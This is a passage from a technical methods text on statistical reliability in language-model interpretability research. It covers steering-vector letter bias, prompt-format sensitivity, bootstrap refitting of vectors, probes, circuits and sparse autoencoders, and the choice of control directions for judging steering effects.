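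If score and size were unrelated, a correlation from only four models would be about equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. But the choice of test items doesn't explain the differences, because the trends for the 36 pairs were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the items. The sign of the correlation also varied across six sizes of Qwen3, with values from −0.62 to nearly +1. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine pairs, assuming the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest.

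### How a vector can move a letter instead of a concept

Suppose a researcher wants to steer a model towards judging behaviour as socially expected. The prompt describes a scenario and lists A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the researcher records activations just before the answer. These activations reflect both the model's judgement and the letter it is about to write. The average difference between activations for expected and taboo behaviours therefore combines "expected rather than taboo" with "C rather than A". A test with the same letters can't separate the two, because either one raises the score for C.

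*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated them by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. The table shows results for NormBank, a dataset of social norms. They are averaged over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The numbers are changes in log odds, so a shift of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer over the opposite answer by about 100.

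| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The push towards the original letter remains strong under every assignment. Averaging the last column gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect follows the meaning, because each meaning is paired with each letter equally often across the six rows and a constant push towards one letter cancels. The average is 1.0, about a fifth of the effect in the original test. Researchers who test with the letters they used to build the vector are using the row with the largest effect rather than a random one.

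Gao and colleagues also located the part of the vector that acts on letters. They calculated which small changes to the activations would raise one letter's score relative to another's, and split the vector into a component along those directions and a remainder. That component had only 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3 per cent of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0 per cent. Recording the activations before the question and options appeared removed 98 per cent of the letter effect, but also more than half of an already small effect on meaning.

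The result varies by model and task. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the identifier, while the other three followed the identifier more. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of social judgements, the average effect followed the meaning under all five reassignments, but that test used different layers and a different steering strength.

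Building the vector from all six assignments and averaging the results partly fixes the problem. In all four models, this made the vector follow meaning more, relative to letters. The effect in the original test fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but when the models had to answer with the label instead of a letter, the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

Earlier work suggests that balancing the letters doesn't fully solve the problem. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomised which letter marked the target answer in 40 datasets. The vectors still steered more easily towards one letter (A for some behaviours, B for others), and in several datasets almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. Randomising removes a constant preference for a letter from the vector, but the vector's effect on a question can still depend on which letter is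 the target. Suppose a vector shifts the score by +2 when the target is B and by −1 when it is A. The average shift is +0.5 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but +1.4 on one where 80 per cent of the targets are B.

A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers can survive swapping the answer letters even if the vector doesn't change what a model writes. Gao and colleagues retested published vectors for refusal, hallucination and sycophancy in two Llama-2 models. After they swapped A and B, the refusal and hallucination effects were 94 to 110 per cent of their original size. But when the models wrote free answers, the refusal vector produced no detectable increase in refusal (the change was −0.13 on a scale of 0 to 10, 95 per cent interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score, but it raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11.

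### Prompts that test the direction, and the chat template

Text around the test question can also change the steering effect. Tan and colleagues added system or user instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that worked well without these instructions usually still worked with them, but the effects were smaller on average. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixed each vector and its strength, then changed the test prompt. For a vector meant to control hallucination in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the score was 0.59 without steering and 0.78 with it. The steered score fell to 0.72 with a rewritten template and to 0.67 with added text giving the model a role. The role text removed more than half of the effect if the unsteered score stayed at 0.59, but the prompt changes may have altered that score too, so each prompt needs its own unsteered baseline. In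 the other three models with reported results for this test, neither change moved the steered score by more than 0.05.

Chat models also take their input in a chat template, a fixed layout of special markers that separates system instructions, user messages and the model's replies. The same sentence can go in the system instructions or the user's message. Gemma 2's template has no place for system instructions, so Noël had to put them in the user's message. Comparing Gemma 2 with other models therefore also involves comparing different templates.

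Noël found a case where the prompt layout decides the result. Archit Manek had released a code notebook with a 2026 study of evaluation awareness. The notebook contains two prompt layouts, one using the system message and one using the user message, and has no record of which produced the published numbers. Noël built a control direction for each layout by randomly reversing the difference within each pair of training prompts, so that the direction carried no information about testing.

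For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211. The control averaged 0.148 under one layout, 2.07 standard deviations below the published score, and 0.206 under the other, only 0.18 standard deviations below. Of the four models Noël checked, one exceeded its control by two standard deviations with the system layout and two others did with the user layout, but none did with both. If the two layouts are equally likely, the estimated control score for Qwen2.5-0.5B is 0.177, with a standard uncertainty of 0.029 from the choice of layout alone. One line in the notebook recording the layout would have removed this uncertainty, which is nearly as large as the remaining gap of 0.034 between the published score and the control.

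Chat templates don't always matter this much. Noël ran Qwen3 with both versions of its template, one of which turns on a thinking mode, and in each case two thirds of the framings gave a positive trend with size. But smaller details can matter. During Noël's project, Windows-style line endings remained after a file format conversion, changed how the model split the text into tokens, and reversed the sign of a main result.

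A prompt's format can also reveal whether it is a test prompt. In the dataset Noël used, the test prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary prompts were real user requests. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could score well by detecting multiple-choice questions.

### When to average over formats

A team whose claim isn't tied to one template should average over formats only if every version of the prompt measures the same thing. Messing requires all versions to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. For LLM judges, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats typing errors, line breaks and synonyms as noise, but treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability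 test.

By this standard, the team in the doubt experiment can treat ten ways of introducing its questions as a sample and average over them. A multiple-choice version of the test would have a different measurand, so the team should report that effect separately. If it averaged a large effect on answer letters with no effect on free text, as in the refusal example, the result would not describe the effect in either format.

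Answer letters are a special case because there are only a few ways to assign them. Testing every assignment equally often cancels any constant bias towards a letter, so the choice of assignment adds no uncertainty to the average. If a team picked one of the six NormBank assignments at random, that choice alone would give a standard uncertainty of 1.9 on an average effect of 1.0.

The prompts used to build a vector are part of the intervention when the claim is about that particular vector, which the team can publish as a file. They are a source of variation when the claim is about a concept or the team is comparing models. The chat template is usually part of the measurand, because developers train a chat model with a particular template and people normally use the model with it. The team should save the exact text the model received, including the markers and line endings.

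To estimate how much the remaining formats matter, the team should run both arms in every template and calculate an effect for each. It should report the standard deviation of these effects, or list every effect, rather than report the gap between the best and worst. Some of the variation comes from the questions and the sampled answers. If each template had its own 100 questions, the effects would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points even if the template made no difference. If the observed standard deviation were 6.6 points, the templates would therefore account for a standard deviation of about 4 points (√(6.6² − 5.2²) ≈ 4.1).

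## Would the same direction, probe or circuit be found again?

A team that refits a steering vector on new data will usually get a similar one if it has at least a hundred training pairs. A refitted probe can point in a different direction with the same accuracy, and a refitted circuit can lose most of its parts. The measured behaviour is often more stable than the fitted object, so how much this variation matters depends on what the team claims.

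Most papers find one direction, probe or circuit and test it on many examples. For instance, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes steering experiments with one fixed random seed and 617 held-out examples. A test set of that size gives a precise estimate of one vector's effect, but it doesn't show how much the effect would change if the vector were fitted to different training data.

### Refitting with the bootstrap

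The team in the doubt experiment can estimate how much its choice of 200 training pairs matters by resampling them:

1. Save the activation difference for each of the 200 pairs.
2. Draw 200 pairs at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and about 37 per cent do not appear at all.
3. Average the differences in the new sample to get a new vector.
4. Calculate the new vector's cosine similarity to the original, and run the behavioural test with it on the same 100 questions.
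5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then calculate the standard deviation of the effects.

Building the new vectors takes almost no computing time, because the model doesn't have to process the pairs again. The behavioural tests take more, but 20 refits are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 16 per cent. Some of the spread comes from randomness in sampling the answers, so the team should also test one vector several times. If the effects have a standard deviation of 5 points across refits and 4 points across repeated runs of one vector, refitting accounts for a standard deviation of 3 points (√(5² − 4²)).

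Resampling the test questions while keeping the vector fixed measures the uncertainty in the vector's score, but not how much the vector would change if it were refitted. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the uncertainty in its classifier's weights, estimated by refitting on 200 resamples of the training data, and the uncertainty in the classifier's score, estimated by resampling the test data.

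A team that wrote several training pairs for each scenario should resample whole scenarios rather than individual pairs, as with grouped test prompts. If the team's claim covers the whole method, including the choice of layer and strength, the team should choose them again in every resample.

### Steering vectors

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested how many pairs a steering vector needs. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat and compared it with vectors built from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 trials at each size. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

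Two teams working separately would agree less than this, because Braun drew every subset from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Suppose each pair's difference is the true average v plus noise. Averaging n pairs divides the noise variance by n, and in thousands of dimensions the remaining noise is nearly perpendicular to v. Two vectors built from separate sets of n pairs then have a cosine similarity of about

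1/(1 + r/n)

where r is the noise variance of a single pair, summed over all dimensions and divided by the squared length of v. A behaviour that reached exactly 0.9 with 100 pairs in Braun's test would have an r of about 31. Two teams with 100 pairs each would then get vectors with a similarity of about 0.76, and two teams with 200 pairs each about 0.87.

When a team's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true direction, the loss of effect depends on whether the team rescales the vector. If it rescales the vector to a fixed length, the component along the true direction is 90 per cent of that length, and the perpendicular component is 44 per cent. An 18-point effect then falls to about 16 points, if the effect is proportional to the component along the true direction and the perpendicular component does nothing. Under the same assumptions, using the plain average without rescaling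 causes no loss on average, because noise lengthens the vector but doesn't, on average, shorten its component along the true direction.

The extra length matters when the number of pairs changes. With r at 31, a vector from ten pairs would be about twice as long as v and would be mostly noise. This could explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths and vectors from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. A team that adds training pairs should therefore choose α again.

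Cosine similarity between steering vectors from different methods is a poor guide to their effects. As the comparison of prompt types showed, nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar average effects. Conversely, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 to one another, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

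Braun found that vectors for more steerable behaviours converged with fewer pairs, but fast convergence doesn't prove that a vector is good. When the two texts in each pair contained opposite instructions and no answer, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 in most datasets, yet those vectors steered no better than the others. A vector also converges quickly when it captures a difference in wording that appears in every pair.

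The similarity between two estimates of the same direction is easier to interpret alongside that direction's similarity to its neighbours. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* describes emotion directions built twice, from separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The two directions for "angry" had a similarity of 0.65, hardly more than the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". For "sad", the similarity between the two directions exceeded the similarity to the nearest other emotion by 0.58. Steering reached the intended emotion when this gap was wide but not when it was narrow.

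### Probes

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral content, such as harm and unfairness, at every layer of OLMo-2 1B. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 32 pairs of training sentences, so many different directions could separate the examples. Accuracy was never below 87.5 per cent and usually close to perfect, although the test sets were very small. But across 200 bootstrap refits, the average similarity to the original direction was only 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers, and nearly always above 0.8 in later layers.

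The random seed used to train a probe can also create a false pattern. Reblitz-Richardson measured the angles between the six directions at 37 points during the language model's training. In an early version without a fixed seed, the average similarity between directions jumped between 0.28 and 0.38, with spikes at regular intervals. The jumps disappeared when he fixed the seed. Fixing the seed makes comparisons between training points fairer, but measuring how much the seed matters requires refitting the probes with several seeds.

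A probe's accuracy sometimes changes with the training seed too. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on the base version of Gemma-4 E4B scored 60, 48 and 63 per cent with three seeds, while one on Llama-3.2-1B Instruct scored 62.5 per cent every time. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the standard deviation of a probe's AUROC across three seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. But when researchers tested probes on a different dataset from the one used for training, it rose to about 0.20 for two models.

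### Circuits

To find a circuit, researchers score the connections between a model's components, called edges, and keep the most important ones. In activation patching, the basic method, they run the model on an original input and on a corrupted version, such as the same sentence with a different year. They then rerun the original input but replace the value passing along one edge with its value from the corrupted run. The change in the output is that edge's score for that input.

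Exact scores need a separate run for every edge and input, and GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them from the gradient:

score ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a and a′ are the activations in the original and corrupted runs, and L is the output measure. The formula approximates the model as linear near the original input. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Researchers then average each edge's scores over a dataset and select the edges with the strongest effects.

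The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in either one, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits.

Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores in GPT-2 small and found that a typical edge's score had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over a dataset reduces this noise, but edges near the cutoff can still move in or out of the circuit.

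They then ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples, on new datasets and on paraphrased prompts to find circuits. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for the five combinations of model and task that had all three tests. In the year task, the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, and in the name task, it must complete a sentence with the right person's name.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
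|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, name | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, name | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, name | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues report averages of 0.561 for the bootstrap and 0.799 for paraphrasing, but the bootstrap average includes a grammar task that had no paraphrased version. They conclude that individual edges depend heavily on the sample, while the general mechanism is less sensitive to rewording.

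The bootstrap should imitate the effect of drawing a new dataset, yet new datasets gave much more similar circuits than the bootstrap did. For Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of inputs, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from new datasets. The two tests therefore probably differed in more than the resampling, and the bootstrap figures may overstate how much circuits would change with new data.

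Analysis choices can matter even more than data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how EAP-IG combined the scores and replaced the activations on the year task produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size, which limits it to at most 0.36. But they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20 and 19 per cent of inputs. On the name task, two methods found circuits of six and nine edges that shared only one, an overlap of 0.071. Both disagreed with the model on 69 per cent of inputs, so neither explains the behaviour well.

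Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold is strict for small circuits, since two six-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of 5/7, or about 0.71.

When several circuits fit the evidence equally well (non-identifiability), even unlimited data would not single one out. But better methods should reduce instability caused by too little data or a poor approximation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits found with a modified method, CEAP, are more consistent across samples of 1,000 inputs than those found with EAP-IG, and reproduce the model's behaviour about as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for image models that keeps only components that recur across 1,000 random deletions from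 the data. Repeating the procedure with new seeds gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973, although new images might change the circuit more than new deletions do.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the EAP family on three simple tasks, and calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small. They also acknowledge that their overlap measure counts every edge equally, so changes among minor edges could hide a stable core. Their data show some sign of such a core, though only seven edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small.

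The evidence conflicts on whether different circuits do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits with an overlap as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs. The paper recommends testing each circuit under the other's conditions before calling them different mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that, on one task in GPT-2 small, circuits from different reasonable analyses agreed in function barely more than expected by chance, although their edges overlapped more than those of random circuits of the same size.

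### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers interpret these features one by one and sometimes use them as steering vectors.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as found again if another SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the 16,384 features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 8 per cent were still unstable after ten times as much training.

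Removing the unstable features affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Together, however, the unstable features spanned a similar subspace in every SAE. Many different pairs of arrows can describe every point in a plane, and each SAE may learn a different pair. In an artificial test, features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, while the others almost always did. Gerasimov and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

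They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but an automated method could still produce convincing explanations for them. Checking stability can therefore reveal a failure that interpretability scores don't show.

SAEs that perform well overall don't necessarily learn the same features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave reconstructions nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Ghosh and colleagues required a one-to-one match in both the directions that detect features and the directions that rebuild the activation, which is a stricter test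 than Gerasimov and colleagues used.

Small dictionaries seem more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 features, of which 93 per cent matched on average between training seeds.

### When do unstable parts matter?

Neither the choice of training prompts nor variation between refits adds uncertainty to a claim about one published vector. A team that claims its method produces effective vectors should include in its uncertainty budget how much the vectors' effects vary across refits, which matters more than how much their directions vary.

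*CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors by averaging the directions of SAE features in a circuit. With two random draws of training examples, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors were more stable, with similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Averaging over many features makes the vector insensitive to which edges the circuit contains. On a toxicity test, steering reduced the behaviour by 0.175, with a standard deviation of 0.011 between draws, though two draws are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

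A steering vector's effect on behaviour isn't enough to show that the model itself uses that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering direction. If moving the activations in some direction leaves the output unchanged, adding that direction to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect. They added random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The trait scores usually changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

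The argument is sound where there are directions that leave the output unchanged, but the experiment doesn't show that the directions it added did so. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added direction as long as the steering vector, it changed Qwen2.5-3B's next-token scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as the steering vector did. In another test, two sentiment vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (a similarity of −0.54) gave similar trait scores, which could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

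Two steering vectors with the same effect on politeness may affect accuracy or refusals differently. This may not matter to someone who only wants a more polite model in the original test setting, but it matters more in deployment. A team that refits its vector should therefore repeat its tests for side effects as well as the test of the target behaviour.

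## What should a steered model be compared with?

An effect of 18 ± 11 percentage points is enough to show that the steered answers in the doubt experiment differ from the unsteered ones, but not that the vector's direction had anything to do with doubt, because an equally strong vector in another direction might have had the same effect. Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random directions, which are the easiest controls to beat. Vectors built from the same training pairs are a harder test, although some can be nearly identical to the tested vector.

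### Random directions

To make a random control, a researcher draws every component of a vector from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the steering vector. To see why the two vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular, choose coordinates in which the steering vector lies along the first axis. Its cosine similarity to a random vector of length 1 is then the random vector's first component. The squares of all d components add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and the typical cosine is about

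1/√d

In Llama 3.1 8B, the dimension d is 4,096 and the typical cosine with a random vector is 0.016. Luo and colleagues measured 0.014 across 320 random vectors in Qwen3-14B, with 90 per cent of the cosines between −0.022 and 0.024. Drawing more random vectors measures the effect of nearly perpendicular vectors more precisely, but it doesn't show what vectors that partly resemble the tested one would do.

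Comparing a steering vector only with a random direction can make its effect look more specific than it is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports that in a Qwen model, the target task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction of the same length. Three structured comparison directions of that length had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than the target vector's. In Llama, the target vector scored 0.82 and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09, so the effect was much more specific there.

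A random direction can also change behaviour by itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B towards or away from story events that change relationships between characters. They generated 100 stories per condition and used one random vector, perpendicular to the steering vector and equally long, as a control. At the two highest strengths, the random vector lowered the share of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, and both 95 per cent intervals excluded zero. At the lower of these strengths, steering towards the events raised their share by 17.1 points and steering away lowered it by 24.4, both relative to the unsteered model. Relative to the random vector, the changes are +23.7 and −17.8 points, so steering towards the events looks stronger instead of weaker than steering away. Jung and colleagues tested only one random vector, so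 they couldn't determine whether a fall of 7 points is typical of random directions or peculiar to that one.

A few random vectors are enough to estimate their average effect, although a significance test needs many. Gao and colleagues used five, and the standard deviation of their adjusted result for the original answer letters was only 2 per cent across the five vectors.

Reversing the steering vector is an easy additional control. In Jung and colleagues' pilot with Gemma 4 31B, subtracting the vector at high strength lowered the share of relationship events by 23.7 points, as intended, but adding it lowered the share by the same amount. Both drops occurred because all 30 stories in each condition had degenerated into text with no recognisable events, which counted as a share of zero. A team that tested only subtraction could have mistaken this for successful suppression.

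### Equal length and equal disturbance

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts because its predictions are more sensitive to some directions than to others. The KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities without steering (p) and with it (q):

KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when steering leaves the predictions unchanged. For a small push of strength c along a direction v, it is approximately

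KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, a push of the same length causes four times the KL divergence, and halving c makes the two equal.

To match vectors this way, Luo and colleagues ran each one on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour, averaged the KL divergence over 16 tokens, and searched for the strength that brought it to between 0.09 and 0.11. They never used the behaviour scores to set the strength, because a team that did so could tune its own vector to win. At a fixed KL divergence, a vector's effect on a behaviour score s is approximately

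Δs ≈ √(2·KL) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest. The result therefore depends on how far the vector moves the behaviour relative to how much it disturbs everything else.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and strength in four models, and found that the random control was harder to beat when matched by KL divergence. On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while each type of control averaged close to zero. The controls' average is weak evidence, because a random vector and its reverse are equally likely and their effects tend to cancel. The upper end of the control distribution is more informative. The steering vector exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile in 96 per cent of combinations with vectors matched by length, and in 84 per cent with random vectors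 matched by KL divergence. Each distribution contained only 20 vectors, so Raj treats these figures as descriptive. For Mistral, the search found a strength that matched the KL divergence for only 82 per cent of the controls.

KL matching equalises how much two directions disturb a model on neutral text, but they may still disturb it unequally on the task, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used KL matching in an experiment that steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know the answer to trivia questions. On questions where a model was wrong and inconsistent, steering raised the share of such admissions by 44, 30 and 18 points, while a random direction at the same KL divergence raised it by 7, 9 and 1.

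Without the same control, steering could have seemed to recover hidden knowledge. In the three models, it corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent of the questions where the main answer was wrong but at least one of five further samples was right. The random direction corrected 6, 6 and 9 per cent. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, these figures can't distinguish steering from the random direction. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as small pushes on nearly tied answers.

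### Controls built from the same data

Luo and colleagues added two kinds of control that resemble the steering vector more closely in their audit, SteerCheck. They tested an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B on 128 questions. The behaviour score was the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers, and the vector raised it by 4.23.

They compared this with 960 other interventions, 320 of each of three kinds, all matched by KL divergence. The isotropic controls were random directions. The principal-subspace controls were random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most. For the sign-randomised controls, they took the activation differences from the original training pairs, flipped the sign of each with probability one half, and averaged them again. This keeps the texts and the method but randomises which answer in each pair counts as the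 positive example.

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Draws at or above 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with tested vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Principal subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25% |

The tested vector beat the first two kinds of control at the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. It narrowly missed that threshold against the third kind, where four controls exceeded it. It would have passed if only two had.

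The isotropic controls raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the tested vector's effect. If the score responded linearly, the random vectors' effects would average to zero, because opposite vectors would have opposite effects. A disturbance of this size therefore tends to raise the score whatever its direction. But reversing the tested vector lowered the score by 3.90, and a general disturbance would not explain that drop.

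All four sign-randomised vectors that exceeded 4.23 were close to the tested vector, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. Reversing pairs at random doesn't reliably remove the direction they share. Among 128 random signs, the numbers of pluses and minuses typically differ by about 11, so about 9 per cent of the shared difference remains after averaging. The differences specific to individual pairs shrink by about the same factor, and matching by KL divergence then scales the whole vector back up to full strength. A control made this way is about as closely aligned with the tested vector as a single training pair is, in either the same or the opposite direction.

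Luo and colleagues express this as

A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

where d_i is the activation difference for pair i, u is the tested vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. A approximates the standard deviation of the cosines, and for this vector it was 0.61, against a measured 0.58. Adding pairs doesn't reduce it. Across 21 combinations of training data, model and layer, all from the Qwen family, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. In the extreme case where every pair had the same difference, half the controls would be exact copies of the tested vector and it could never pass. Consistent training pairs, normally a good sign, therefore make this test harder.

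Using equal numbers of plus and minus signs avoids much of this alignment because the shared difference cancels exactly, but variation between pairs can still leave some.

Raj's experiments also reversed pairs independently. The steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of these controls in only 72 per cent of the combinations, a smaller share than when the controls were random vectors of either kind. Some of the failures may likewise come from near copies.

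### What SteerCheck's negative result means

To pass the whole audit, the vector had to beat all three kinds of control on both its average effect and its effect on the worst-affected questions. Luo and colleagues measured the latter by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which was −1.5. On those questions steering moved the score the wrong way, and the result didn't stand out from any kind of control. They had checked how well the test of the average detects vectors of known quality but hadn't done the same for the worst-affected questions, so they don't know how good a vector must be to pass that part.

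The audit did not establish the full claim of specificity. The vector clearly outperformed perpendicular directions, but many directions that only partly resembled it did nearly as well. Across all 960 controls, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91 per cent. If this holds elsewhere, a refitted vector with a cosine of 0.76 to the original would lose much less of its effect than if effect were proportional to cosine. These averages are only a rough guide, because they pool three kinds of control and cover one behaviour in one layer of one model.

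Luo and colleagues also ran positive controls to check that a vector could pass this kind of audit. They built vectors that made Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite continue English text in French, and others that made the models less toxic. Both language vectors and the DeepSeek toxicity vector passed, but the Qwen toxicity vector did not. These tests used 512 items, 999 controls of each kind and balanced signs, so they don't show that a good vector would have passed the original audit, which used 128 items and independent signs.

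A pass also depends on exchangeability, which means that if the labels carried no information, each pair's difference would be equally likely to point either way. None of the three results still passed under a conservative check that allowed a small departure from this assumption. In one of the training sets, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Reversing a pair swaps these words along with the intended meaning, so a vector that represented only the word "No" could pass. Remapping the answer letters addresses the same weakness in multiple-choice tests.

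### When the judge limits the comparison

Free-text answers have to be scored, and a comparison with hundreds of control vectors produces too many for people to read. Luo and colleagues tested a model on 64 facts, each in two versions, one with a user who was wrong about the fact and one with a user who was right, and collected 246,528 answers. Gemma 3 27B labelled all of them, and three people rated a sample of 1,368.

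The human raters agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the automatic judge often disagreed with them. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages accuracy over the categories, was 0.56, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required. It scored zero on at least one of the main categories. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the free-text comparison with control vectors as descriptive, and base their conclusions on the human ratings of the steered and unsteered answers.

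With DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points, with no detectable loss when the user was right. With Qwen, the gain was 1.6 points, compatible with no effect. The multiple-choice version had favoured Qwen, the only model that kept its score when the user was right. The human ratings can show that steering changed DeepSeek's answers, but without a reliable judge they can't show that a random direction would have changed them less.

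### Prompting

Someone deciding whether to use a steering vector also needs to know whether a prompt would work as well. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They scored how clearly the answers expressed a target concept and averaged eleven measures of side effects. No activation-steering method made the answers express the concept more clearly than prompting did without also causing larger side effects.

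In one comparison on the smaller model, with scores from 0 to 2, prompting raised concept expression by 0.96 and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.11. Steering with a simple difference of averages raised expression by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. Some trained steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but with larger side effects. Giving every side effect equal weight is a choice, and a user who cares about only one might rank the methods differently. A prompt's success is not evidence about what a steering vector represents, so comparing steering with prompting can't replace the other controls.

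### Controls for probes

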